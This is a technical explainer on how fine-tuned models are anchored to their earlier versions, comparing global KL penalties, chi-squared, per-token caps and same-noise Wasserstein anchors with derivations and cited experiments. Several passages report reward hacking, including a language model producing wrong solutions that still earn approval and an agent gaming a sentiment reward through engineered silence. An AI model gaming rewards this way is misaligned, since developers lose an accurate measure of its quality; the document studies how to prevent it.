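# Anchoring a Fine-Tuned Model to Its Predecessor's Outputs, Sample by Sample

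## Why fine-tuned models are held near their starting point

In fine-tuning, a developer takes a network already trained on a large body of text, images or robot demonstrations and adjusts its weights for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate new examples. Fine-tuning against a reward needs no such examples, because the model produces outputs, a scoring function gives each one a number, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives aesthetic scores for pictures and docking scores for molecules as typical rewards. For language models, the score often comes from a second network trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks a calculation.

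In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, the current model generates a group of outputs for each prompt. The algorithm scores each output, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the probability of outputs with a positive result and lowers the probability of the others. This rule does not refer to the model from which training began, so qualities that the reward does not measure can drift. Papers call that frozen starting point the base, reference or pretrained model; "earlier model" here covers all three.

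### How the models produce an output

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the prompt and the tokens so far, and the sampler draws one.

Diffusion image generators start from pure random noise and remove it in steps. At each step the network takes in the noisy image and the prompt and computes the centre of a normal distribution, from which the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image. A flow model also turns noise into an image, but it computes a velocity, the direction in which to move the noisy image next. Its usual sampler adds no randomness, so the starting noise, set by a number called the seed, determines the picture. Reward training needs varied attempts to compare, so *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds fresh noise at every step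 during training and leaves it out afterwards.

A control policy maps a state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. For a robot arm, the state might be a camera image and a set of joint angles. Some recent policies are flow models, which turn the state and a sample of random noise into an action. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers these models.

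What counts as "the same input" when comparing two models depends on their type. For a language model, the input is the prompt and all preceding tokens, and the comparison is between the two models' next-token probabilities. For an image model, the input is the prompt and the noise. Together these determine one image from each model, and the two images are called a same-noise pair. For a policy, the input is the state, plus the noise if the policy uses any.

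### Reward hacking, diversity collapse and forgetting

Reward hacking occurs when the training score rises but the quality it was meant to measure stays flat or falls. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) call a reward hackable if some model that maximises it does worse than the earlier model on the true objective. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, to render text legibly. The reward depends only on the number of wrong letters, so a blurred background does not lower it. After 600 training steps without any restraint, the text score had risen from 0.58 to 0.93. Meanwhile, an aesthetic score fell from 5.07 to 4.67, a human-preference score from 9.70 to 8.11, and accuracy at composing scenes with several objects from 0.63 to 0.52.

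Training a language model on a reward can teach it unintended behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model answers questions about its own solutions, and those answers determine its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to produce wrong solutions that still received a "Yes". In a milder case that reached the public, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its goblin mentions. During training, however, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion on prompts without the personality, where that reward did not apply.

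Diversity collapse is the loss of variety among a model's outputs for the same prompt. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports a test in which versions of the language model Llama 3.1 were asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, with 1,500 valid answers collected from each. The pretrained model spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight lean towards 7, while Meta's own fine-tuned version answered 7 most of the time. In their Flow-GRPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained an image model on a human-preference reward with no restraint keeping it near its starting point. The usual quality measures held up, but the pictures converged on one style, with "different seeds producing nearly identical results".

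Lost variety can come from training stages other than reward training, and it isn't always harmful. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open language model Olmo 3 through its training stages on 15 tasks. One version, which went through supervised fine-tuning, preference training and then reward training, ended with 38% of the pretrained model's variety of meaning, and a second ended with 34%. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reward training kept 93%. The largest single drop, 62% of the original variety, came when the first version imitated reasoning written by two teacher models. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. Restricting the comparison to correct outputs left 38% of the decline on one coding benchmark and 83% on an instruction-following benchmark.

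Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities that the new training did not target. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model was trained to navigate from written descriptions using compass directions, then tested using left and right. The starting model got 80.8% of steps right on the test. Supervised fine-tuning cut that to 1.3%, while reward training raised it to 91.8%. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports the same contrast in language models and in a simulated robot arm that was trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers. Forgetting is therefore a stronger reason to hold a model near its starting point in supervised fine-tuning than in reward training.

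### KL divergence and the global penalty

All three failures involve movement away from the earlier model, and the usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over outputs *y* drawn from the first:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is never negative and is zero when the distributions are identical, but it depends on the order of P and Q. If π is the new model and π₀ is the earlier one, the reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), averages over the new model's outputs, and the forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the earlier model's.

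A small example shows how much the direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose the earlier model gives two answers to a prompt, each half of the time, and the new model gives the first answer nine times in ten. The reverse KL is 0.37 nats and the forward KL is 0.51. If the new model then drops the second answer altogether, the forward KL becomes infinite, while the reverse KL rises only to 0.69. Reverse KL therefore adds only a modest penalty for losing an answer completely. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training signal has the same weakness, because the penalty acts only on outputs that the new model still generates.

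Shenfeld and colleagues found that the forward KL divergence, measured only on the new task, predicted forgetting on old ones, accounting for 96% of the variance in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. The match is imperfect, and *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) looks for a further explanation in how well training preserves a language model's internal circuits. Keeping the divergence small also doesn't necessarily require a penalty. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues ran reward training with and without a KL penalty and got much the same balance of learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

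A global penalty charges for the divergence between the new and earlier output distributions, averaged over inputs *x* and outputs. In its standard form, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\big]$$

where r is the reward and the coefficient β sets how much reward a nat of divergence must earn; the optimum is the earlier distribution reweighted towards high-reward outputs. Choosing β is a compromise. As the *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* authors describe it, a strong penalty preserves diversity and slows learning, and a weak one risks collapse. Practice has shifted, too. Lambert's *Lecture 10* notes that many recent recipes for reasoning models and software agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty towards the earlier model at all. Several of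 them instead limit drift from the policy that generated the current batch of training data, which is a different anchor.

### What makes an anchor per-output

A per-output anchor compares the new model with the earlier one on a particular input, output, step or token and limits how much they differ there. It might penalise the squared distance between the images the two models generate from the same noise, or cap the change in each token's probability.

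An ordinary KL penalty measures an average difference between the two models. It is easily mistaken for a per-sample penalty because nobody can sum over every possible text or image, so the average has to be estimated from samples. In the procedure Lambert describes, the new model writes an answer, both models assign probabilities to its tokens, and the difference between the two total log-probabilities is the estimate. Individual terms in the average can be negative. In the two-answer example, the first answer contributes +0.53 nats and the second −0.16. The second answer has become five times rarer, yet its term lowers the total.

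Under a global penalty, small changes elsewhere can offset a large change on one output. An average divergence of 0.1 nats over a hundred prompts may mean 0.1 on each, or 10 on a single prompt and none on the other ninety-nine, and the penalty is the same. Individual outputs can even change without any penalty. Suppose an image model draws a red car from one seed and a blue car from another, and fine-tuning swaps the two. The distribution of pictures is unchanged, so its divergence from the earlier one is zero, yet both seeds now give a different picture.

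A cap on each token prevents such trade-offs, because restraint on one token does not loosen the limit on the next. A sum of squared distances over a batch restricts them less. No term can be negative, so no output subtracts from the total, and doubling one difference quadruples its penalty, but the model can still keep the total down by holding other outputs still. In Flow-GRPO, the "KL" penalty at each denoising step equals a weighted squared difference between the two models' velocities at the same noisy image, so it is effectively a per-output anchor despite its name.

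Experiments on these anchors need to test whether the anchor keeps training stable, so that the reward does not collapse suddenly mid-run, whether it resists reward hacking, as judged by measures not used in training, and whether it preserves variety among outputs for the same prompt. A model that never changed would pass all three tests, so the results mean little without the reward reached. When Lambert and colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Flow-GRPO's image models reached the same scene-composition score of 0.95 with a KL penalty as without it, and the penalty preserved their picture quality, but training took longer.

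## What an average divergence penalty restrains and what it permits

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and its form shows how far the penalty lets a model move on any one prompt.

### The solution for a single prompt

Fix a prompt *x* and let the new model take any distribution over answers. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,r(x,y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

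with the probabilities summing to one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the short derivation. The expression is strictly concave in π, so it has a single maximum. At that maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, which means that the derivative is the same for every answer:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}-\beta=\text{constant}$$

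Solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'|x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

Each answer's new probability is its earlier probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.1 over another answer multiplies the odds between them by 2.7, and an advantage of a full point multiplies them by about 22,000. Two answers with the same reward keep their old odds relative to each other. An answer that had zero probability under the earlier model still has zero probability.

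Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, reach the same formula from the opposite direction, by finding the distribution closest to the earlier model among those that achieve a given average reward. Neither version of the problem requires variety, so the new model has only as much as the formula leaves, which can be a narrow group of high-scoring answers when β is small.

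The full objective averages these single-prompt problems over all prompts. No term combines output probabilities from different prompts, so each problem can be solved separately, with the same β in all of them. If one more nat of divergence on a prompt would raise reward by more than β, the optimal model moves further from its predecessor on that prompt. The objective sets no limit on the divergence for any individual prompt.

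A bounded reward sets a loose ceiling on the divergence. The solution must do at least as well on the objective as the earlier model, whose divergence from itself is zero, so the divergence on a prompt cannot exceed the range of the reward divided by β. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) uses this comparison as a step in a proof. For a reward between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the ceiling is 10 nats, which is the divergence produced by making an answer certain when the earlier model gave it once in 22,000 attempts.

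Some theoretical work, such as *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), instead requires the divergence to stay below a fixed limit on every prompt. The solution has the same exponential form, but each prompt generally needs its own multiplier in place of the shared β, with a larger multiplier for prompts that offer large rewards.

### A small average over a thousand prompts

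In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, the new and earlier models have identical distributions on 990. On the other 10, the new model always gives one particular answer, to which the earlier model gave probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. The KL divergence on each of those 10 prompts is log(1/e⁻⁵) = 5 nats, so the average over the whole set is 10 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.05 nats.

The formula produces almost exactly this pattern under ordinary conditions. Suppose the favoured answer on each of the 10 prompts earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, while all answers to the other 990 prompts score the same. With β = 0.1, the optimum gives the favoured answer a probability of 99.3% and leaves the answer probabilities on the 990 prompts unchanged. Doubling β to 0.2 lowers the favoured answer's probability to 50%, which is still about 75 times what it was before fine-tuning.

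A small change on every prompt can give the same average of 0.05 nats, for instance if each of the 1,000 prompts had two equally likely answers and the new model gave one of them 66% of the time. In the concentrated case, however, the new model keeps only one of the old model's answers to each of ten prompts, and if the reward is wrong on those ten, the model learns the error in full despite the penalty. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* makes the similar point that a limit on the total distance does not stop training from reversing which of two answers the model favours.

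### Charging more for large changes

The chi-squared divergence squares the differences in probability and divides by the earlier probability:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\frac{(\pi(y)-\pi_0(y))^2}{\pi_0(y)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]-1$$

On one of the ten changed prompts, the chi-squared divergence is e⁵ − 1, or about 147, while the KL divergence is 5. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, chi-squared is 1.47 for the concentrated change and 0.10 for the mild, even change, a roughly fifteenfold difference between two runs with the same average KL.

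Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue for a chi-squared penalty on statistical grounds. (Their definition of the divergence includes a factor of one half, so their figure for the changed prompt would be about 74.) They consider a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers sampled from the earlier model. It is accurate on answers the earlier model often gave, because the data contain many of them. An answer with probability e⁻⁵ appears only about once in 148 samples, so the reward model has few examples of it to learn from.

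The ratio of new to old probabilities measures how much this matters. If *e(y)* is the reward model's error on an answer, then the average error that the new model meets satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}|e|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

The last factor is the typical error on the earlier model's answers, which the comparison data keep small. The factor before it is the square root of one plus chi-squared, which is 1 on an unchanged prompt and about 12 on a changed one. Chi-squared therefore tracks how far the reward model's accuracy carries over to the new model, in a way that KL does not.

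The two penalties also lead to different optima. For rewards between 0 and R, the KL solution can increase an answer's probability by a factor of up to exp(R/β). With a penalty that adds chi-squared to KL, the factor is at most on the order of 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and about 11.

Huang and colleagues turned this into a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that fits a language model directly to pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with the KL penalty built into the formula. DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio *z*. Their version, χPO, uses *z* + log *z*. They compared the two on summarising Reddit posts, with these win rates:

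| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row uses the settings that earlier work treats as standard for DPO, and its gap is smaller than the standard errors. The benefit appears when training runs for longer or the penalty is weak. The experiment covers one task and a fixed set of comparisons. If developers can keep collecting judgements on the new model's own answers, the reward model has fewer blind spots and the argument for chi-squared is somewhat weaker.

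Used alone, chi-squared can push an answer's probability to zero even though the earlier model sometimes gave that answer. KL prevents this at the optimum, which is partly why Huang and colleagues keep it in the mixture. Their penalty is still an average over prompts, so it heavily penalizes a large change on one prompt but doesn't limit the size of that change.

### The largest divergence and the average

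Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced a limit on worst-case divergence to reinforcement learning in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, but set it aside almost at once. They studied policies that act over many steps, such as controllers for simulated walking robots. Their anchor is the policy from the previous training step, so it moves during training and does not hold a model near its original starting point.

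Their problem was to predict from data gathered by the old policy how well an updated one would do. The natural estimate, written L below, credits the new policy with better actions but assumes that it will visit each state as often as the old one did. If the new policy behaves differently in some state, it may end up in places that the old data barely cover. Schulman and colleagues proved that the true return η of the new policy satisfies

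$$\eta(\pi_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;L(\pi_{\text{new}})-C\,\max_s \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot|s)\big),\qquad C=\frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here γ is the discount applied to future rewards at each step, and ε is the largest amount by which any action in any state is better or worse than the policy's average. An update that raises the right-hand side cannot make the policy worse. The guarantee depends on the state with the largest divergence, so small changes in other states do not offset a large change in one.

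Schulman and colleagues left this penalty out of their practical algorithm because, with γ = 0.99, C is about 39,600 times ε, and a penalty that large allows only tiny steps. They set a hard limit on the divergence instead. Limiting the maximum would require a separate constraint for every state, which they judged impractical to solve, so they limited the average over the states that the old policy visits. They called this a heuristic approximation.

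They tested the approximation on cart-pole, the one problem where the maximum was tractable, in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, and they concluded that the average has a "similar effect". But the policy was linear and had only six parameters, which left little room to change behaviour drastically in one state and nowhere else. The maximum and the average differ sharply when that kind of change happens, so the result is little evidence about a network with billions of parameters. Later methods that limit the change in each token's probability apply the stricter idea in a form that developers can compute.

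### Spending a budget all at once

An average over prompts can hide a large change. So can the total divergence of a long conversation or a long series of actions, because it is a sum over steps and most of it may come from a few of them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) examined this second case with a theorem and an experiment in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

The theorem concerns an ideal imitator, a predictor that learns from a record of what trusted people did and estimates what they would do next. The imitator is a weighted mixture of all computable hypotheses about those people, with more weight on shorter programs. For any event E that has never happened and any goal U, every hypothesis in the mixture has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then pursues U almost perfectly. The twin's program needs Δ extra bits of instructions, so its initial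 weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Since E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the record equally well.

When E occurs, the imitator therefore gives the single-minded pursuit of U a probability of at least about 2^−Δ, even if the people it imitates would never act that way. A reward-trained agent anchored to this imitator can wait for E and then switch to pursuing U. Switching adds roughly Δ bits of KL divergence in total, however long the new behaviour lasts. If the extra instructions took 20 bits, for instance, the total would be about 14 nats.

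The length Δ depends on how simple the goal and the event are to describe. More training data helps only by using up the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They conclude that a small divergence from an imitation of trusted people does not guarantee a small divergence from the people themselves.

Nobody can build the ideal imitator, because it would have to consider every possible program. The experiment therefore used a real model, the open language model Mixtral, to look for the same behaviour. The task was a 256-token conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and the agent under training wrote the teacher's. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive it sounded from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. A frozen copy of Mixtral also served as the anchor for the teacher.

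Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual constant penalty per token but could not find a workable value. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and with a larger penalty the agent never learned anything. They then designed a policy that cannot exceed a set KL budget over the whole episode, and ran it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty line from the teacher tends to draw an empty line from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral for a dependable reward of 0.5. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent used much of its allowed divergence on the first few lines to set up this mutual silence. Staying silent then added almost no divergence, because Mixtral itself predicts another blank line after a transcript full of them. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which added divergence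 only once and fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. A limit of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but it still used nearly all of that limit to move towards silence.

GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Taken at face value, a 10-nat budget permits behaviour that Mixtral shows in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. In their view, the agent had moved much further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's.

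Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total divergence budget fixed lowered the average divergence per token. The share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A low average per token is therefore poor evidence that a long transcript resembles what the earlier model would have written. A cap on each token's divergence would have blocked the largest departures at the start, but perhaps not a switch made through many small ones.

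The experiment is small: three runs with the larger budget and four with the smaller, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the agent had learned too little. It also does not confirm the whole theory, because silence was easy to reach due to its simplicity, whereas the theorem requires the best strategies to be simple because they are the best. As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring to a more cautious imitator that asks a person for help when it is unsure, but no one yet has a practical way to train one.

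### When the reward's errors have heavy tails

In the silent-teacher case, the budget was large enough to allow damage. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that under one assumption about the reward, even an arbitrarily small budget can allow damage. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an output and X is the reward's error. They assume that the rewards of the earlier model's outputs have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of a reward above *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−*at*) as *t* grows.

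Given a heavy-tailed reward with a finite mean, they prove that for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy whose mean reward exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the earlier model is below ε. The proof constructs the policy. Choose a very high threshold *t* and raise the probability of scoring above it to *c*/*t*, without changing the relative odds of outputs on either side of the threshold. These rare outputs score more than *t* each, so together they add at least about *c* to the mean. Their cost is approximately

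$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(U>t)}$$

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, and the cost falls towards zero as the threshold rises.

The divergence needed to raise the mean reward depends on how heavy the reward's tail is. Suppose the probability of scoring above *t* is *t*⁻³, and take *t* to be a million and *c* to be 10. The new policy produces one of the extreme outputs once in 100,000 attempts, gains at least 10 in mean reward, and diverges from the earlier model by about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail of e^(−*t*), the same change would require a divergence of about 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for light-tailed rewards in general, bounding the divergence also bounds the mean reward.

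If true quality has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, the mean reward can grow without limit even as the divergence goes to zero, while mean quality ends up no higher than the earlier model's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then weakening the penalty raises the true quality of the optimal policy without limit.

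The theorem shows that bad policies exist very close to the earlier model, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are only one family among many that score highly. The construction does not work with a bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail one.

Real reward models also did not show the heavy tails that the theorem requires. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. They tested both on random token sequences, and Starling also on text written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on the Llama text looked roughly normal. Scores on random tokens were ambiguous for Starling and light-tailed for the Pythia model. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would diverge by 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in mean reward, a much worse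 trade-off than the one in the theorem.

Light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are also light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. The assumption that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. In other experiments, quality fell when models were heavily optimised against reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happens because errors and quality are related, as the features that mistakenly raise a score may also make an answer worse.

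### Answers the new model has stopped giving

All the cases so far involve a model doing something new. The penalty is also weak at bringing back something that the model used to do, since it acts only on outputs that the new model still generates. The gradient that Liu and colleagues derive in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* shows how little correction a rare answer receives:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\left(r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

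Suppose the earlier model gave an answer half the time and the new model gives it once in 10,000 attempts. When the answer appears, the penalty gives it a strong push, adding 8.5β to its reward. But fewer than one in a thousand training groups of eight samples contain it. The average push, weighted by the answer's frequency, is under 0.001β. Penalising the answers that the new model now overproduces frees some probability, but this goes to other answers roughly in proportion to their current probabilities, so the lost answer gets almost none.

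The exact solution does not have this defect. It assigns a nonzero probability to every answer the earlier model could produce, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that a KL penalty prevents collapse. That is true of the optimum, although these probabilities can be very small when β is small. Training reaches the optimum only if it keeps sampling the answers it needs to correct. The reward gradient is also biased. Li and colleagues show that when two answers earn the same reward, plain policy-gradient training on a single prompt widens the probability gap in favour of the more common one.

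Forward KL weights each answer by its frequency under the earlier model, even if the fine-tuned model no longer gives that answer. Estimating forward KL requires answers sampled from the earlier model. Training on such answers, known as replay, is the corresponding remedy for lost answers.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports experiments in which a model trained with reverse KL settled on one style of solution, while a model trained with forward KL used several. Dymetman's *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses pass-or-fail rewards, for which the natural target is the earlier model restricted to its correct answers. Reverse KL cannot be used directly with that target, because the divergence is infinite for any model that ever makes a mistake. According to the paper, the reverse-KL form of the standard objective causes models to collapse onto a few safe answers.

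Keeping more of the old answers does not always help. On mathematics problems with a small Qwen model, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better than forward KL, probably because the forward version left the model's output more random than the task required.

### What the penalty buys and what it costs

KL still has an advantage over some simpler measures, such as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A total variation limit of 0.05 allows 5% of the new model's outputs to be something the earlier model would never produce, whereas KL becomes infinite if the new model gives any probability to such an output. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the reward, which may be the ones to avoid if the reward is faulty.

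When the reward is flawed, the penalty limits how far the model can follow it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls this a last-resort hedge, because the model still maximises the same wrong score over a smaller range. The hedge's usefulness depends on the earlier model. In a theoretical study of planning tasks, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety when the earlier model is already capable, with some loss of training accuracy. If the earlier model gives a valid next step a low probability, the penalty also stops that probability from growing much. Flow-GRPO's image models fit the favourable case, since they kept their picture quality under a penalty, though they took longer to train.

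*Wrong the Same Way* shows that a penalty can do harm. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply single digits. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible two-digit answers, so they could compute every probability exactly. They made the grading program accept one particular wrong answer to each problem as well as the right one. They measured hacking as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, averaged over problems.

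In the exact solution with a KL penalty, right answers and accepted wrong answers keep the same odds relative to each other as in the earlier model, because they earn the same reward. Training only moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones. Hacking should therefore stay at the earlier model's level of about 13% for any value of β.

Training without a penalty did better than that when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. Hacking fell by 10.4 percentage points, and true accuracy rose from 44% to 97.8%. This happened because all 64 problems share the same weights. A wrong answer accepted on one problem was rejected on the other 63, and each rejection also made it less likely on the problem where it was accepted.

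With β raised to 0.3, hacking returned to the earlier model's level and accuracy fell to 82.1%. The penalty restored the earlier model's mix of right and wrong answers, preventing an improvement that training would otherwise have made. It also limited progress on the hardest problems, because at this β the odds of an accepted answer against a rejected one increase only 28-fold, which is too little to overcome a very low starting probability.

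The opposite happened when the marking program accepted the same wrong answer on every problem. No problem made that answer less likely, and hacking rose by 66 points under GRPO with no penalty. Returning to the earlier model's mix would have been a large improvement. Even without a penalty, the direction of the change also depended on the size of the training steps. Li and colleagues themselves planted the wrong answers in the model before reward training began, and they have not yet tested the effect on a full-sized language model.

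## Matching the earlier model's output from the same noise

A KL penalty depends only on how often each model gives each output. With an image generator or a flow policy, a developer can compare the models more literally, by feeding both the same input and the same noise and penalising the distance between the two results. If f(x, z) is the new model's output for input *x* and noise *z*, and f₀(x, z) is the earlier model's, the anchor is the average squared distance over same-noise pairs:

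$$A=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\|f(x,z)-f_0(x,z)\|^2$$

Training then maximises the reward minus αA, where the weight α has the same role as β in the KL penalty. Comparing the two models' outputs only makes sense if the noise fully determines each output, as it does with the usual flow sampler. No equally simple distance exists between two pieces of text, so language-model distillation compares next-token probabilities instead.

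### A bound on the Wasserstein distance

The squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance over which one distribution's outputs must move to turn it into another. Formally, it is a minimum over all the ways of pairing the new model's outputs with the earlier model's, provided that each output still occurs as often as its own model produces it:

$$W_2^2(\pi,\pi_0)=\inf_{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\lambda}\,\|y-y'\|^2$$

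Drawing noise *z* and putting f(x, z) beside f₀(x, z) is one such pairing, because the left-hand outputs follow the new model's distribution and the right-hand ones the earlier model's. The average for one pairing cannot be lower than the minimum over all of them, so for every input

$$W_2^2\big(\pi(\cdot|x),\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\|f(x,z)-f_0(x,z)\|^2$$

The right-hand side becomes A when averaged over inputs. Park, Li and Levine (2025) use this argument in *Flow Q-Learning* to interpret their training loss as a Wasserstein penalty. Finding the best pairing would require searching over many samples at each training step, whereas a same-noise pair needs one draw.

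A small value of A guarantees that the two distributions are close, but they can also be close when A is large.

### An example with two outputs

Suppose the noise is positive half of the time and negative the other half, and the earlier model outputs +1 for positive noise and −1 for negative noise. Four possible new models compare with it as follows:

| New model | Reverse KL | Squared Wasserstein distance | Same-noise anchor |
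|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps the two outputs | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Always outputs +1 | 0.69 | 2 | 2 |
| Outputs +1.01 and −0.99 | infinite | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

The swap leaves the KL divergence at zero, as with the red and blue cars earlier, but every draw of noise now gives a result two units from the old one, so the anchor is 2² = 4. If the new model always outputs +1, half of the draws are unchanged and the other half move by two units, so the anchor is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The last row shows an advantage of distance-based measures for robot actions. A shift of 0.01 in a joint angle is trivial, but under KL the shifted outputs count as entirely new.

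The anchor also responds sooner to a loss of variety. If one draw in twenty switches from −1 to +1, the KL divergence is 0.005, less than 1% of its value at full collapse, while the anchor is 0.2, already 10% of its value at full collapse. Unlike reverse KL, the anchor still pulls the model back towards −1 after a full collapse, because it samples noise and the earlier model maps half of those draws to −1.

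The drawback is that the anchor penalises any change in which noise produces which output, even though such a change is harmless unless a user needs a particular seed to keep giving the same picture. A different assignment might be easier for the new model to represent, or might let it reach a better distribution more directly.

The two penalties also lead to different optima. If the model is flexible enough to treat each noise draw separately, it picks the output *y* that maximises r(y) − α‖y − y₀‖², where y₀ is the earlier model's output. For a smooth reward, setting the derivative to zero gives

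$$y=y_0+\frac{\nabla r(y)}{2\alpha}$$

The KL solution only reweights the earlier model's outputs, while the same-noise solution moves each one toward higher reward, possibly to an output the earlier model never produced. The penalty for a move cannot exceed the reward it gains, so for a reward with range R, an output moves a distance of at most √(R/α). In the example, suppose +1 has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. Moving an output from −1 to +1 adds a penalty of 4α, so the variety is fully preserved if α is above 0.25 and completely lost if α is below it. Real networks share weights across noise draws and inputs, so this limit describes what training aims for but isn't guaranteed to hold.

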